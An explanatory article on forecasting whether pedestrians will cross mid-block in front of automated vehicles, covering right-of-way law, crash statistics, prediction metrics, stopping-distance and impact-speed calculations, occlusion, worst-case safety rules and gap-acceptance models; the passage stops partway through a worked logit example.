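# Predicting pedestrian crossings at mid-block for autonomous vehicles

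## Mid-block crossings and the prediction task

Pedestrian crossing prediction is the task of forecasting whether a person near the road is about to step into it, using sensor data from a moving vehicle, which researchers call the ego vehicle. For example, a woman is standing at the kerb of a four-lane city street, about halfway between two sets of traffic lights and across from a pharmacy. A driverless car is 60 metres away, approaching at 50 km/h. Its time to arrival, the time it would take to reach her crossing line at its present speed, is 4.3 seconds. She looks up the road, then down at her phone. The car may be unable to stop if it waits until she is in the lane, but it would make little progress on a busy street if it braked for everyone who stands like this. The automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the driving, therefore has to act on a forecast.

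### Crossing types and right of way

A mid-block crossing is any place between intersections where a person crosses the road, with or without markings. In US law, it counts as a crosswalk only if it has them. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) defines crosswalks in its national manual of signs and markings, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). At an intersection, a crosswalk exists wherever the sidewalk would run if it continued across the road, even without markings. Anywhere else, a crosswalk exists only where markings on the surface indicate one. An "unmarked crosswalk" can therefore exist only at an intersection.

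An unsignalized crossing has no traffic light to assign the right of way. Engineers also use a narrower term, "uncontrolled", which in FHWA's *Guide to Improve Uncontrolled Crossings* means a crossing with neither a signal nor a stop sign. Some marked mid-block crosswalks have yellow beacons that flash when a pedestrian activates them. The beacons draw attention to a warning sign but do not assign the right of way.

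At a marked crosswalk without a signal, drivers must yield to a pedestrian who is crossing, and the pedestrian must not step out in front of a vehicle too close to stop. The details vary by state, according to FHWA's *Crosswalk Marking Selection Guide* (2023). Some states require drivers to stop and others only to yield, and the duty may cover the whole road or only the driver's half. Local rules also differ on whether a person still at the kerb has the right of way, which affects how early a car must respond.

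Outside a crosswalk, the duty to yield shifts from the driver to the pedestrian. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Crossing at other than crosswalks*, a pedestrian there must yield to all vehicles, and between two adjacent signalized intersections may cross only in a marked crosswalk. The woman going to the pharmacy would break that law even if she yielded. New York City now lets people cross at any point, but according to ABC News' *Crossing against the light?*, they still lack the right of way outside a crosswalk. Even so, the Illinois code, in the text given in Justia's *Illinois Vehicle Code. Article X* (2005), requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian.

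In practice, drivers often don't yield to pedestrians. *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks* (Cangut and Alver, 2026) cites a yielding rate of only 29%. In field tests at uncontrolled intersection crossings, FHWA researchers found that drivers yielded less often as speeds rose. Pedestrians know from experience that drivers may not yield, and whether they step out depends partly on what they expect the car to do.

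### Deaths away from intersections

The latest official US figures are for 2024, when 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's fact sheet *Pedestrians* (2026), 73% of the deaths occurred away from intersections and 18% at them. The other 9% occurred in places such as road shoulders, sidewalks and driveways, which the agency counts separately whether or not an intersection was near. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, classify the same federal records differently and count 5,279 deaths, or 74.6%, away from intersections.

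Both figures include deaths other than those at mid-block crossings. About 12% of the deaths on roads of known type happened on interstates, where the victims include stranded motorists, construction workers and tow-truck drivers. Fewer than three quarters of the pedestrians killed were crossing a city street between intersections, and neither figure counts them separately.

### Why these places are hard

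At a signalized intersection, a vehicle can use the light to predict much of what people will do next. Mid-block there is no signal phase, so the timing of a crossing depends on the traffic and on the person. The entry point isn't fixed either. A painted crosswalk narrows it to a few metres of kerb, and a map can store the crosswalk's position in advance, but where people habitually cross between two shops, there may be nothing to map.

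Traffic is also often faster mid-block because vehicles aren't slowing to turn. Jackson and colleagues report that 11.9% of pedestrian crashes with non-turning vehicles in recent years were fatal, compared with 1.1% of those with turning vehicles, and they attribute the difference to speed. Arterials, the main through-roads, accounted for 63% of the 2024 pedestrian deaths on roads of known type.

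A person who walks out from between two parked cars is hidden from the sensors until almost the moment they enter the lane, a problem researchers call occlusion. A child whom a Waymo robotaxi struck in Santa Monica, California, in 2026 was hidden in this way. If the sensors did not record the pedestrian's last half second of movement, a model cannot use it to predict the crossing.

Training data include few examples of the hardest cases. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (Rasouli and Kotseruba, 2024) breaks down the test samples in PIE, a widely used collection of video filmed from a car. Of the 1,255 samples that led to a crossing, the car faced a red light in 827 and was standing still in 792. Only 113 had no traffic light, and that count does not separate mid-block crossings from crossings at unsignalized intersections. The car was moving faster than 30 km/h in only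 25. The samples are overlapping video clips, so the number of different people is even lower. Night footage is also limited. Cangut and Alver combined PIE with two other collections and describe the result as mostly clear-weather daytime footage, whereas NHTSA reports that 76% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

### From sensing to braking

Forecasting is one of several steps, and a forecast can be no better than the input it receives from the earlier ones. In a conventional design, the steps are as follows.

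1. Sensing: cameras record images of the street, while lidar and radar send out laser pulses and radio waves and measure the reflections.
2. Detection: software finds the woman in the data, draws a box around her and labels her a pedestrian.
3. Tracking: the system links that box to the boxes from earlier moments, so that it has one person with a history. Her speed and direction come from this step, since a single image gives only her place.
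4. Prediction: a model takes the history, together with other cues, and produces a probability that she will cross, a set of future positions, or both.
5. Planning: the system compares possible manoeuvres, such as holding speed, easing off or stopping, against the forecast and against the traffic behind.
6. Braking: the controller sends a command, pressure builds in the brakes and the car slows.

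Each step takes time, and the car keeps moving throughout, so its stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the brakes engage. Errors in one step also affect the steps after it. If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is nothing to track, and if the tracker loses her and starts a new track, the predictor loses the record of her earlier movement. A fault of this kind preceded the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman. Some newer systems train one network to do several of these jobs at once, but the later decisions still depend on the sensors detecting the pedestrian.

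Most research on crossing prediction isolates the fourth step. Cangut and Alver, for example, ran their models offline on boxes from recorded video, and they note that they did not address delay on a vehicle's own computer. A good score in such a test reflects prediction alone, because detection and tracking were largely done beforehand.

### Intention, crossing and trajectory

Papers use similar names for three different outputs. Crossing intention is the pedestrian's decision or wish to cross, which may never lead to a crossing. Crossing prediction is a forecast of whether the person will start to cross within a stated time. Trajectory prediction is a forecast of the person's position at each future moment.

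The woman at the kerb shows how crossing intention, crossing prediction and trajectory can differ. She wants to get to the pharmacy, so she clearly intends to cross. But she sees the car coming and sets off along the sidewalk towards a painted crosswalk further up. The right crossing prediction for the next three seconds is therefore "no", and the right trajectory, at a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, is a 4.2-metre line that stays on the sidewalk. If the car braked on her intention alone, it would stop for someone who is not stepping out, but her intention still helps it prepare in case a gap opens and she changes her mind. Rasouli and Kotseruba use a similar case, of a person going to a store, to argue that traffic affects when and where people cross far more than whether they want to.

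Viewers of the PIE videos judged that 1,285 pedestrians intended to cross, but only 499 crossed in front of the car. Part of the gap arises because the viewers counted an intention to cross anywhere, not only in the car's path. The intention labels are also averages of the viewers' judgments, and nobody asked the pedestrians what they intended.

The literature uses the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" loosely. Rasouli and Kotseruba found them about equally common in paper titles and texts, with both nearly always meaning a forecast of the action. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do distinguish the inner decision from future presence on the road in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*. Cangut and Alver define intention as a commitment to enter the road within 0.5 to 1.0 seconds, which makes predicting intention very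 close to predicting the crossing itself. Because a paper's title may not show which of the two it predicts, a reader comparing results has to check what the labels record.

### Position, head orientation and distance

Recent position is the most common input. In video work, it is usually the centre of the box around the pedestrian in each frame. Cangut and Alver divide the coordinates by the width and height of the image, so that footage from different cameras is comparable, and add velocity and acceleration. Velocity is the change in position divided by the time between measurements. For example, a person who goes from 1.2 metres behind the kerb to 0.5 metres behind it in half a second is approaching at 1.4 metres per second. Unlike positions in metres, positions in an image shift when the car moves, even if the pedestrian is standing still, so the model has to separate the two motions.

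Researchers use head orientation, the direction a pedestrian's head faces, as a sign of where the pedestrian's attention is. A vision model can estimate the angle from the image of the head, though at 60 metres the head may be only a few pixels. Other studies rely on human annotators. Ashayer and colleagues took their head and gaze cues from annotators' written descriptions, so a car would have to observe these cues equally well by itself for their results to apply.

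Head orientation is an ambiguous cue even when it is measured well. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018), a survey of behavioural studies, reports that most pedestrians look before they cross, but that people in groups pay less attention and often accept shorter gaps in traffic. A pedestrian whose head is turned towards the car may have decided to wait or may be checking the road before stepping out, while one whose head is turned away may not want to cross or may be unaware of the car.

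Lidar measures a pedestrian's distance from the vehicle most directly. It times a laser pulse's round trip and multiplies half that time by the speed of light, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means the person is 30 metres away. Radar can use the same principle. A single camera has to infer distance, for instance from apparent height. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall who fills 57 pixels is about 30 metres away, but a child 1.2 metres tall who fills the same 57 pixels is about 21 metres away.

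Distance also matters because pedestrians use it to decide whether to cross. Gap acceptance is the choice to cross in the time or distance left before the next vehicle, and Rasouli and Tsotsos report that people judge a vehicle's distance better than its speed. A vehicle 30 metres away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h and in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, but a pedestrian who judges by distance may step out in both cases.

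### How researchers score a forecast

The observation window is the stretch of past data that a model receives, and the prediction horizon is how far ahead it forecasts. A common window is half a second of video, or 15 frames. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's work, the crossing came one to three seconds after the window ended, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 seconds in Cangut and Alver's. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second, so two models with equal scores but different horizons can differ greatly in usefulness.

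Suppose that 100 people stand near the kerb and 20 of them cross within the horizon. That 20% is the base rate. A model predicts 25 crossings, of which 16 happen. Its precision, the share of predicted crossings that happen, is 16 out of 25, or 64%. Its recall, the share of actual crossings that it predicted, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 = 0.71

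Accuracy is less informative here. This model correctly classifies 87 out of 100 pedestrians, but one that always predicted "no crossing" would correctly classify 80 and miss everyone who crossed.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. If the same model is used on a street where only 20 people in 1,000 cross, and it still identifies 80% of them and raises false alarms at the same rate among the rest, it gives 16 correct warnings and about 110 false ones. Precision falls from 64% to 13%. Many people near a mid-block kerb are waiting for a bus or walking past, so precision measured on a data set with many crossings may not hold on the street.

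Models with similar F1 scores can differ in how they trade missed crossings against false alarms, which matters for safety. One of the models that Cangut and Alver tested used only each person's own motion and had a recall of 88.8%, a precision of 79.8% and an F1 of 84.1%. Another also used the movements of nearby pedestrians and had a recall of 84.1%, a precision of 85.0% and an F1 of 84.6%. The second model has the slightly higher F1, but it misses about 16 of every 100 people who cross, compared with about 11 for the first. It also raises fewer false alarms, which in an automated vehicle would mean less needless braking.

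Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives 50 people a 20% chance of crossing and 10 of them cross, it is well calibrated on that group; if 25 cross, its estimate was far too low. For a planner that weighs the risk of a collision against the drawbacks of braking, calibration matters as much as ranking pedestrians correctly by how likely they are to cross. Ashayer and colleagues adjust their model's probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. For example, dividing a raw score of 2.2 by 2 gives 1.1, which lowers the probability from 90% to 75%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of pedestrians from least to most likely to cross.

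Trajectory forecasts need a different measure, displacement error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, either averaged over the forecast or taken at its end. If a forecast is off by 0.2 metres after one second, 0.5 after two and 1.1 after three, the average error is 0.6 metres and the final error is 1.1. Displacement error ignores direction. An error of 0.6 metres along the sidewalk changes little for the car, but the same error across the kerb can mean that a pedestrian predicted to be standing at the edge of the lane is actually in it.

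## Calculations of how much warning a vehicle needs to yield

How early a forecast must come depends partly on how quickly the vehicle can stop. A car travelling at speed v doesn't slow at all during the system delay τ, the time its computer and brakes take to respond, so it first covers a distance of vτ. It then brakes at a constant deceleration a and covers another v²/(2a) before it comes to rest. Its stopping distance is therefore

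d = vτ + v²/(2a)

Dividing by v turns this distance into a time to arrival, which is the warning the car needs:

t = τ + v/(2a)

A car that receives its warning when it is t seconds from the crossing line at its current speed stops exactly at the line. Stopping takes longer than t, a total of τ + v/a, because the car slows as it approaches the line. At 30 mph, with half a second of delay and hard braking, the car needs 1.5 seconds of warning and stops 2.4 seconds after receiving it.

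### Warning times at three speeds

Half a second is a plausible delay for an automated system. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) gives one breakdown for automatic emergency braking: 170 milliseconds to sense that braking is necessary, about 50 for detection error and 200 to brake, for a total of about 0.42 seconds. *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (2013) cites brake build-up times from 0.1 seconds in a well-tuned system to 0.5 seconds. A slow prediction model adds computing time to the delay.

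A deceleration of 7 m/s² is reasonable for hard braking on a dry road, and is also the maximum for the simulated car in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023). The table uses 3 m/s² for gentle braking.

| Speed | Warning and distance, hard braking (7 m/s²) | Warning and distance, gentle braking (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 1.0 s, 8 m | 1.8 s, 13 m |
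| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 1.5 s, 20 m | 2.7 s, 37 m |
| 45 mph (72 km/h) | 1.9 s, 39 m | 3.9 s, 78 m |

In benchmarks, models usually predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds after the observation window ends. With one second of warning, a car can make a hard stop from about 16 mph and a gentle one from only 7 mph. With two seconds, the limits rise to 47 mph and 20 mph. Two seconds is therefore enough for a hard stop on most city streets, but not for a gentle stop from 30 mph.

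Vinkestijn and You (2026), in *GLANCE-LT*, argue for longer horizons on similar grounds. They calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h, and conclude that a vehicle must predict a crossing two to four seconds ahead. Their figures fit the formula above if the delay is a little under two seconds, which is a human reaction time. An automated system responds faster, so it can make an emergency stop with less warning than they calculate, though two to four seconds is about right for gentle braking.

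Benchmarks also measure the time until the pedestrian starts to cross, whereas the formula measures the time until the car arrives. A person who steps off the kerb one metre outside the car's path takes another 0.7 seconds to reach it at 1.4 metres per second, which gives the car a little extra time. A slippery road increases the warning needed by much more than this. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, note that deceleration in winter can fall below 1 m/s². At exactly 1 m/s², a car at 30 mph needs 7.2 seconds of warning, well beyond the horizons that crossing benchmarks test.

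Forecasts also become less accurate the further ahead they look. The best version of Vinkestijn and You's model had an F1 score of 0.78 one second before the event, 0.73 at three seconds and 0.66 at four. A car braking gently from 45 mph has to rely on the four-second forecast.

### Impact speed when the warning comes late

If the warning T is shorter than t, the car is still moving when it reaches the crossing line. It has a distance of v(T − τ) in which to brake, and braking over a distance x reduces the square of the speed by 2ax. This gives

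impact speed = √(v² − 2av(T − τ))

for any warning between τ and t. With a warning shorter than τ, the car arrives at full speed. At 30 mph with hard braking, one second of warning leaves an impact speed of 21 mph, and 1.3 seconds leaves 12 mph. Because the square of the speed falls evenly with distance, the first half of the braking distance takes the car from 30 to 21 mph and the second half removes the other 21. The last few metres of braking therefore matter most. López Rosado, Chien and colleagues (2016), in *Certainty and Critical Speed for Decision Making*, developed an analytical model of crash speed and stopping distance alongside track tests of two cars with pedestrian emergency braking.

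Injury risk rises steeply with impact speed. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers, reports that the risk of death is 1% at 20 mph, 19% at 35 mph and over 80% at 50 mph. If a car travelling at 45 mph brakes hard with one second of warning, it hits the pedestrian at 36 mph. With 1.5 seconds, it hits them at 25 mph, which cuts the risk of death from about 20% to probably a few percent. Injury risk also depends on the vehicle's shape. At 27 mph, a car of median height had a 30% chance of causing serious injuries, compared with 62% for a pickup of median height.

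Even a late forecast can help by giving the vehicle time to slow before impact. *Understanding the Role of Covariates in Numerical Reconstructions of Real-World Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Collisions* (Lindgren, 2025) cites tests of dummy heads hitting a car's hood, in which a 10 km/h reduction in impact speed lowered a standard head-injury measure by up to 92%. According to *Will it stop?* (2026), regulators require emergency braking systems to avoid the collision at speeds up to 40 km/h, but only to reduce its severity at higher speeds, up to 60 km/h.

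### The claim that 0.16 seconds halves injuries

Papers on crossing prediction often justify the work by claiming that braking a fraction of a second earlier makes injuries much less severe. In one version, *A Real-Time Predictive Pedestrian Collision Warning Service for Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Kim, Ka and colleagues, 2020) states that emergency braking 0.16 seconds earlier could reduce the severity of injuries "down to 50%". It cites two papers for this. One presents a path-prediction model for pedestrians at unsignalized crosswalks, and the other, judging by its title, is about combining different kinds of information in group decisions. Neither appears to be a study of injuries. Kim and colleagues give no speed, braking rate or measure of severity, and the origin of the claim remains unclear.

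The impact-speed formula can at least show when the claim would be true. Kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of speed, is a rough proxy for severity here. The table gives results for a car that brakes hard from 30 mph after a half-second delay.

| Warning | Impact speed | Impact speed with 0.16 s more | Fall in impact energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 s | 30 mph | 27 mph | 17% |
| 0.80 s | 25 mph | 22 mph | 24% |
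| 1.14 s | 17 mph | 12 mph | 50% |
| 1.30 s | 12 mph | no impact | 100% |

Each extra 0.16 seconds of hard braking removes the same amount of energy, equal to 2a × 0.16/v of the original. That is 17% at 30 mph and 11% at 45 mph. Whether this halves the remaining energy depends on how much the car had already lost. The claim that it does holds for a car that would otherwise have hit someone at about 17 mph, but is too optimistic for one that has hardly begun to brake. Energy is also an imperfect measure, since the risk of death rises faster than the square of speed over much of the range.

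Small time gains still matter to designers because some methods differ by margins of this size. *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models* (Quintero, Parra and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses shoulder and leg movements to detect that a standing person has begun to walk. In motion-capture recordings made under ideal conditions, it detected the start 125 milliseconds after the first knee movement, with 80% accuracy. A system that took another 0.16 seconds would lose the equivalent of one row in the table.

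### When a forecast justifies braking

Let p be the probability that the pedestrian will be in the car's path if the car carries on. If the car doesn't brake, it risks a collision with cost C. If it does, it risks a needless stop with cost N. Braking is the better choice when

p × C > (1 − p) × N

or, rearranged, when p > N/(N + C). Suppose that a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless emergency stop. The car should then brake as soon as p exceeds 2%. The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and somebody has to choose it for a real vehicle, whether openly or by tuning the software until it seems to drive sensibly.

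This p is usually smaller than the probability that the person will cross at all, since many people wait for the car to pass. Calibration matters because the threshold is low. If a model gives 1% when the true probability is 3%, the car would not brake when it should.

Published F1 scores are a poor guide to performance at such low thresholds. Vinkestijn and You chose the threshold that gave each model its best F1. For well-calibrated probabilities, that threshold is half of the best F1, which would make it about 33% for their four-second forecasts. A planner that brakes at 2% would brake for more of the people who cross, but also for many more who don't.

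Light early slowing can use a lower threshold than an emergency stop because it costs so little when it turns out to be needless. It also achieves less, so the comparison has to include the share e of the collision cost that the action removes:

p × e × C > (1 − p) × N

Suppose slowing slightly when there is no need is a twentieth as bad as a needless emergency stop, and slowing removes 30% of the expected harm. If a collision is given the same weight as before, the threshold falls from 2% to about 0.3%. If slowing removed less than a twentieth of the harm, its threshold would be above 2%.

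Slowing helps largely by giving the car more time to decide whether to stop. If a car travelling at 30 mph, 50 metres from someone at the kerb, holds its speed for two seconds, it then has 0.3 seconds left to choose a hard stop. If it slows at 1 m/s² for those two seconds, to about 26 mph, and then holds that speed, it has 0.9 seconds left. In the extra 0.6 seconds the person may turn away or step down from the kerb, and either movement improves the forecast. If the person stays put and the car speeds up again at the same rate, it ends up about four metres, or 0.3 seconds, behind where it would have been.

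Some braking systems use a time limit instead of an explicit probability. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) describes a weak first stage followed by full emergency braking. The first stage starts only if the predicted crash point lies within the car's stopping distance and the crash is no more than, for example, two seconds away. The time limit is there because the earlier the car brakes, the more likely it is that the danger would have passed without braking. But with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 3 m/s², a two-second limit means the first stage can stop the car only from speeds up to 20 mph. Above that speed, the second stage must finish stopping the car, or the car hits at a reduced speed.

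### What false alarms cost

The cost N includes the danger to people behind. Suppose an automated car brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 mph for someone who was never going to cross. A driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a common assumption in crash reconstruction, then brakes just as hard. The second car hits the first at about 22 mph. If the automated car had braked at 3 m/s², the driver behind could have avoided it by braking at 3.9 m/s². A needless gentle stop is therefore much safer than a needless hard one, which is another reason to set their thresholds separately.

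Abrupt, overcautious braking also causes passenger discomfort and disrupts traffic, according to *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019). Repeated false alarms may lead a human driver to ignore the system or turn it off, so it can't help in the rare case when it is right. Passengers in a driverless car may stop using the service. Lost trust is much harder to quantify than a rear-end crash, but it belongs in N as well.

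Manufacturers at first made little use of prediction. Kooij, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Context-based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, describe the braking systems of the time as relying mainly on the pedestrian's position to avoid false activations. They point out that an error of just 30 centimetres in that position can put a person inside or outside the car's path. A walking adult covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds. Another way to limit false alarms is to delay braking while the system confirms the danger, as the Uber vehicle in Tempe did, but the delay adds directly to τ.

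### People hidden by parked vehicles

These calculations all assume that the car can see the pedestrian. Suppose instead that a woman is standing just in front of a parked van, hidden from a car that will pass the van with one metre of clearance. If she walks out at 1.6 metres per second, she reaches the car's path in about 0.6 seconds. At 30 mph the car covers 8 metres in that time, and it needs 20 metres to stop. The car therefore hits her if it is between 8 and 20 metres away when she steps out. If it is farther away, it stops before reaching her. If it is closer, its front has already passed when she gets there, though she could still walk into its side.

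At 17 mph the dangerous range shrinks from about 11 metres long to 3, running from 5 to 8 metres. The worst possible impact also falls, from 28 mph to 15 mph. Lower speed helps in both ways even if the vehicle doesn't know whether a pedestrian is there. A behavioural forecast can't help until the pedestrian emerges. Before then, a model could at most learn that people are more likely to emerge in some places, such as outside a school.

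To rule out a frontal collision whenever she steps out, the car must be able to stop in the time she takes to reach its path. With clearance c and walking speed u, that means

τ + v/(2a) ≤ c/u

With hard braking, the highest safe speed is 4 mph with one metre of clearance and 23 mph with two. If there is no oncoming traffic, moving over by a metre can therefore help more than any realistic reduction in speed. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run at 10 km/h, and at that pace the safe speed with two metres of clearance is only 7 mph. The standard European test of this situation, in which a child-sized dummy emerges from behind a parked vehicle, uses 5 km/h.

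The position of the sensor matters slightly. Graubohm and colleagues work out, by similar triangles, how close to the car's path a fully hidden person can be. For a sensor level with the front bumper, the distance is

c + w(c + y)/s

where w is the person's width, s the distance from the car's front to the front of the parked vehicle, and y how far the sensor sits from the side of the car nearest the parked vehicle. At 5 metres, with one metre of clearance and a person half a metre wide, a sensor on the near corner leaves room for someone to hide 1.1 metres from the path. With a sensor two metres across, on the far corner, the figure is 1.3 metres. The difference is worth about an eighth of a second of walking.

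Graubohm and colleagues then simulated a car that always obeys such a speed limit. They assumed a one-second delay, braking at 6.5 m/s² and a pedestrian walking at 1.6 metres per second, none of which is a worst case. On a narrow street with a posted limit of 30 km/h, three parked recreational vehicles and only 0.325 metres of clearance, the car slowed to below walking pace passing each vehicle. The test section took 29.1 seconds to drive, compared with 16.8 without the rule. With extreme assumptions, including near-frictionless roads and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds. They consider even the milder version unworkable, and suggest either changing the street so that people can't step out right beside traffic or making a public decision that some of these collisions are unavoidable.

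Like parked cars, vehicles stopped in the next lane can hide a pedestrian from a car driving straight on. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) includes this case, which can easily happen on a multi-lane road between intersections. A camera elsewhere on the street may have a clear view. Kim and colleagues' system would use such cameras to warn approaching vehicles 1.5 seconds ahead, but they designed it for intersections and assumed that messages would arrive without much delay.

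### Probable behaviour and worst-case behaviour

A planner can act on what a pedestrian will probably do, or it can prepare for the worst that the pedestrian could reasonably be expected to do. The best argument for forecasting is that nearly everyone on a sidewalk stays there. A car that prepared for any of them to step out would crawl down every busy street, whereas a forecast lets it slow only for the few who look likely to cross. A forecast can also let the car slow early. In the PIE videos, Vinkestijn and You found that 73% of people who would cross four seconds later already had their heads turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who would not. The shares moving towards the road were still similar at that point (38% and 30%), so a system that waited for movement would miss the chance to brake gently.

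Worst-case bounds are useful because they don't depend on the forecast being right. Engineers write down their assumptions about how fast a person might move, how long the car takes to respond and how hard it can brake, then calculate the safe speed with arithmetic that an outsider can check. The result applies equally to a person unlike anyone in the training data. Errors can still come from the sensors or the written assumptions.

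The best-known method of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes, for example, the RSS rule for following another vehicle. The rule calculates the safe gap by assuming that the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, while the one behind accelerates as hard as it can throughout its reaction time and only then brakes moderately. IEEE 2846, a 2022 engineering standard, also emphasizes the assumptions that safety models make about other road users.

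RSS is harder to apply to pedestrians than to vehicles. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a car is not responsible under RSS for hitting a person who emerges from behind an obstruction if the car stopped accelerating once the person became visible and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than the person's. To meet the speed condition, a car may have to pass parked vehicles at under 10 km/h. Yet Mobileye's own documents describe it as too defensive to slow down for everyone who might emerge. Graubohm and colleagues find these positions contradictory. They also object that RSS is designed to determine who is responsible for a collision, not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

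The bound therefore has to be "reasonable", and deciding what is reasonable again requires a judgment about probable behaviour. German law already makes such a judgment. Under its principle of trust, a driver need not expect an adult on the sidewalk to run into the road without warning, but the principle doesn't cover children or people who clearly have impaired judgment. A car applying the same distinction would have to recognise a child before it could choose the right bound.

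The two approaches can work together if each controls a different decision. Worst-case geometry can set the maximum speed beside parked vehicles and the last moment for hard braking, while a forecast can trigger earlier, gentler slowing within those limits. If the forecast can only make the car more cautious, the worst-case protection remains even when the forecast misses a pedestrian. Letting it also relax a limit, for example because an adult has looked at the car and appears to be waiting, speeds up traffic but makes the protection depend on the forecast. The system in Tolksdorf (2026) estimates the uncertainty of its pedestrian predictions and chooses the manoeuvre with the least risk, which may include steering around the person as well as braking.

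When the car is 60 metres from the woman across from the pharmacy and travelling at 50 km/h, it can hold its speed for 1.5 seconds and still stop gently, or for 2.8 seconds and still stop in time by braking hard. It can ease off at once if the forecast gives even a small chance that she will step out, since doing so has almost no downside. By 1.5 seconds it must decide whether the chance is high enough for a gentle stop. If it is still approaching at full speed at 2.8 seconds and she begins to step into its path, it has to brake hard whatever the forecast was.

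## Field recordings of people crossing mid-block, and models fitted to them

The rule for when to brake depends on the probability that a person at the kerb will step into the car's path. Researchers can estimate this probability by filming a stretch of road, recording the traffic each time someone crosses or waits, and fitting a formula to the results. Traffic researchers were already studying crossing decisions by the early 1950s.

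### Accepted gaps in different places

Yannis, Papadimitriou and Theofilatos (2010), in *Pedestrian gap acceptance for mid-block street crossing*, filmed people on Solonos Street in central Athens, at a mid-block point with no crossing controls. They recorded only while the nearby traffic lights let vehicles through, and left out periods of congestion, so every pedestrian faced moving traffic. They timed each accepted gap from when the person was ready to step off until the front of the next vehicle passed the crossing line.

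The 243 records include gaps that people accepted (54%) and gaps they let pass. The gaps averaged 3.3 seconds and ranged from 0.5 to 11.1 seconds. Vehicles averaged 25 km/h. People waited 6.2 seconds on average, though one waited 37.

In a gap of 3.3 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.6 metres, which is enough to clear one lane but not two. Anyone who accepts such a gap on a wider road is either crossing lane by lane or counting on the driver to slow down. Someone crossing lane by lane steps off once the near lane is clear and deals with the next lane on reaching it. Stepping onto the road is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a pedestrian will cross in front of a car in the far lane, since they may still stop at the lane line. The approaching vehicle was in the far lane in a quarter of the Athens records.

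Accepted gaps elsewhere are often longer. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (Terwilliger, Toyoda and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier American fieldwork in which 85% of accepted gaps were between 5.3 and 9.4 seconds. Rasouli and Tsotsos cite a comparison in which Indian pedestrians accepted gaps of 2 to 8 seconds and German pedestrians accepted gaps of 2 to 7 seconds. These ranges overlap almost completely, so a pedestrian's country is a much weaker predictor of their choice than the length of the gap.

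The difference between Athens and the United States is larger, but it may not be cultural, because people need longer gaps to cross wider roads and the Athens average includes gaps that people rejected. Yannis and colleagues do expect national differences. They filmed in Athens because most earlier work came from northern and western Europe or the United States, where roads serve pedestrians better and people follow the rules more.

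Engineers often reduce a site's data to one number, the critical gap. Raff's method defines this as the length at which the number of shorter gaps that people accepted equals the number of longer gaps that they refused. In a "dilemma zone" around the critical gap, some people go and others wait. *Pedestrian gap acceptance behavior at unsignalized mid-block crossing under mixed traffic conditions* applies Raff's method to crosswalks in Bangkok and finds that the critical gap and the dilemma zone differ with the number of lanes. A critical gap measured on one street may therefore be wrong for a wider street in the same city.

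People also behave differently when they cross with others, though not always in the same way. Rasouli and Tsotsos report that drivers yield more readily to groups of three or more, which may be one reason people in groups accept shorter gaps. In Athens, people with a companion accepted gaps about 10% longer than people alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level, and only 11.5% of the records involved a companion.

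### A logit model of gap acceptance

A critical-gap model assumes that pedestrians wait when the gap in traffic is shorter than a threshold and cross when it is longer. A logit model gives a probability of crossing that rises smoothly with the gap, and it can include other influences. In *Modeling of Pedestrian Gap Acceptance for Improving Safety of Uncontrolled Mid-Block Crosswalks*, Sun, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2005) filmed several crosswalks and found that a logit model performed better than a critical-gap model and a simpler probability model.

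Yannis and colleagues fitted one to the accepted gaps and the longest refused gaps on Solonos Street. It first calculates a score:

U = 2.161g − 0.25w + 1.078c + 0.969k − 5.241

Here g is the gap and w the time the person has waited, both in seconds. The term c is 1 if the approaching vehicle is a passenger car, k is 1 if there are illegally parked vehicles, and each is otherwise 0. The probability of crossing is then

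P = e^U / (1 + e^U)

Suppose a man has waited six seconds beside illegally parked vehicles, and the next vehicle is a passenger car three seconds away. His score is

U = 6.483 − 1.5 + 1.078 + 0.969 − 5.241 = 1.789

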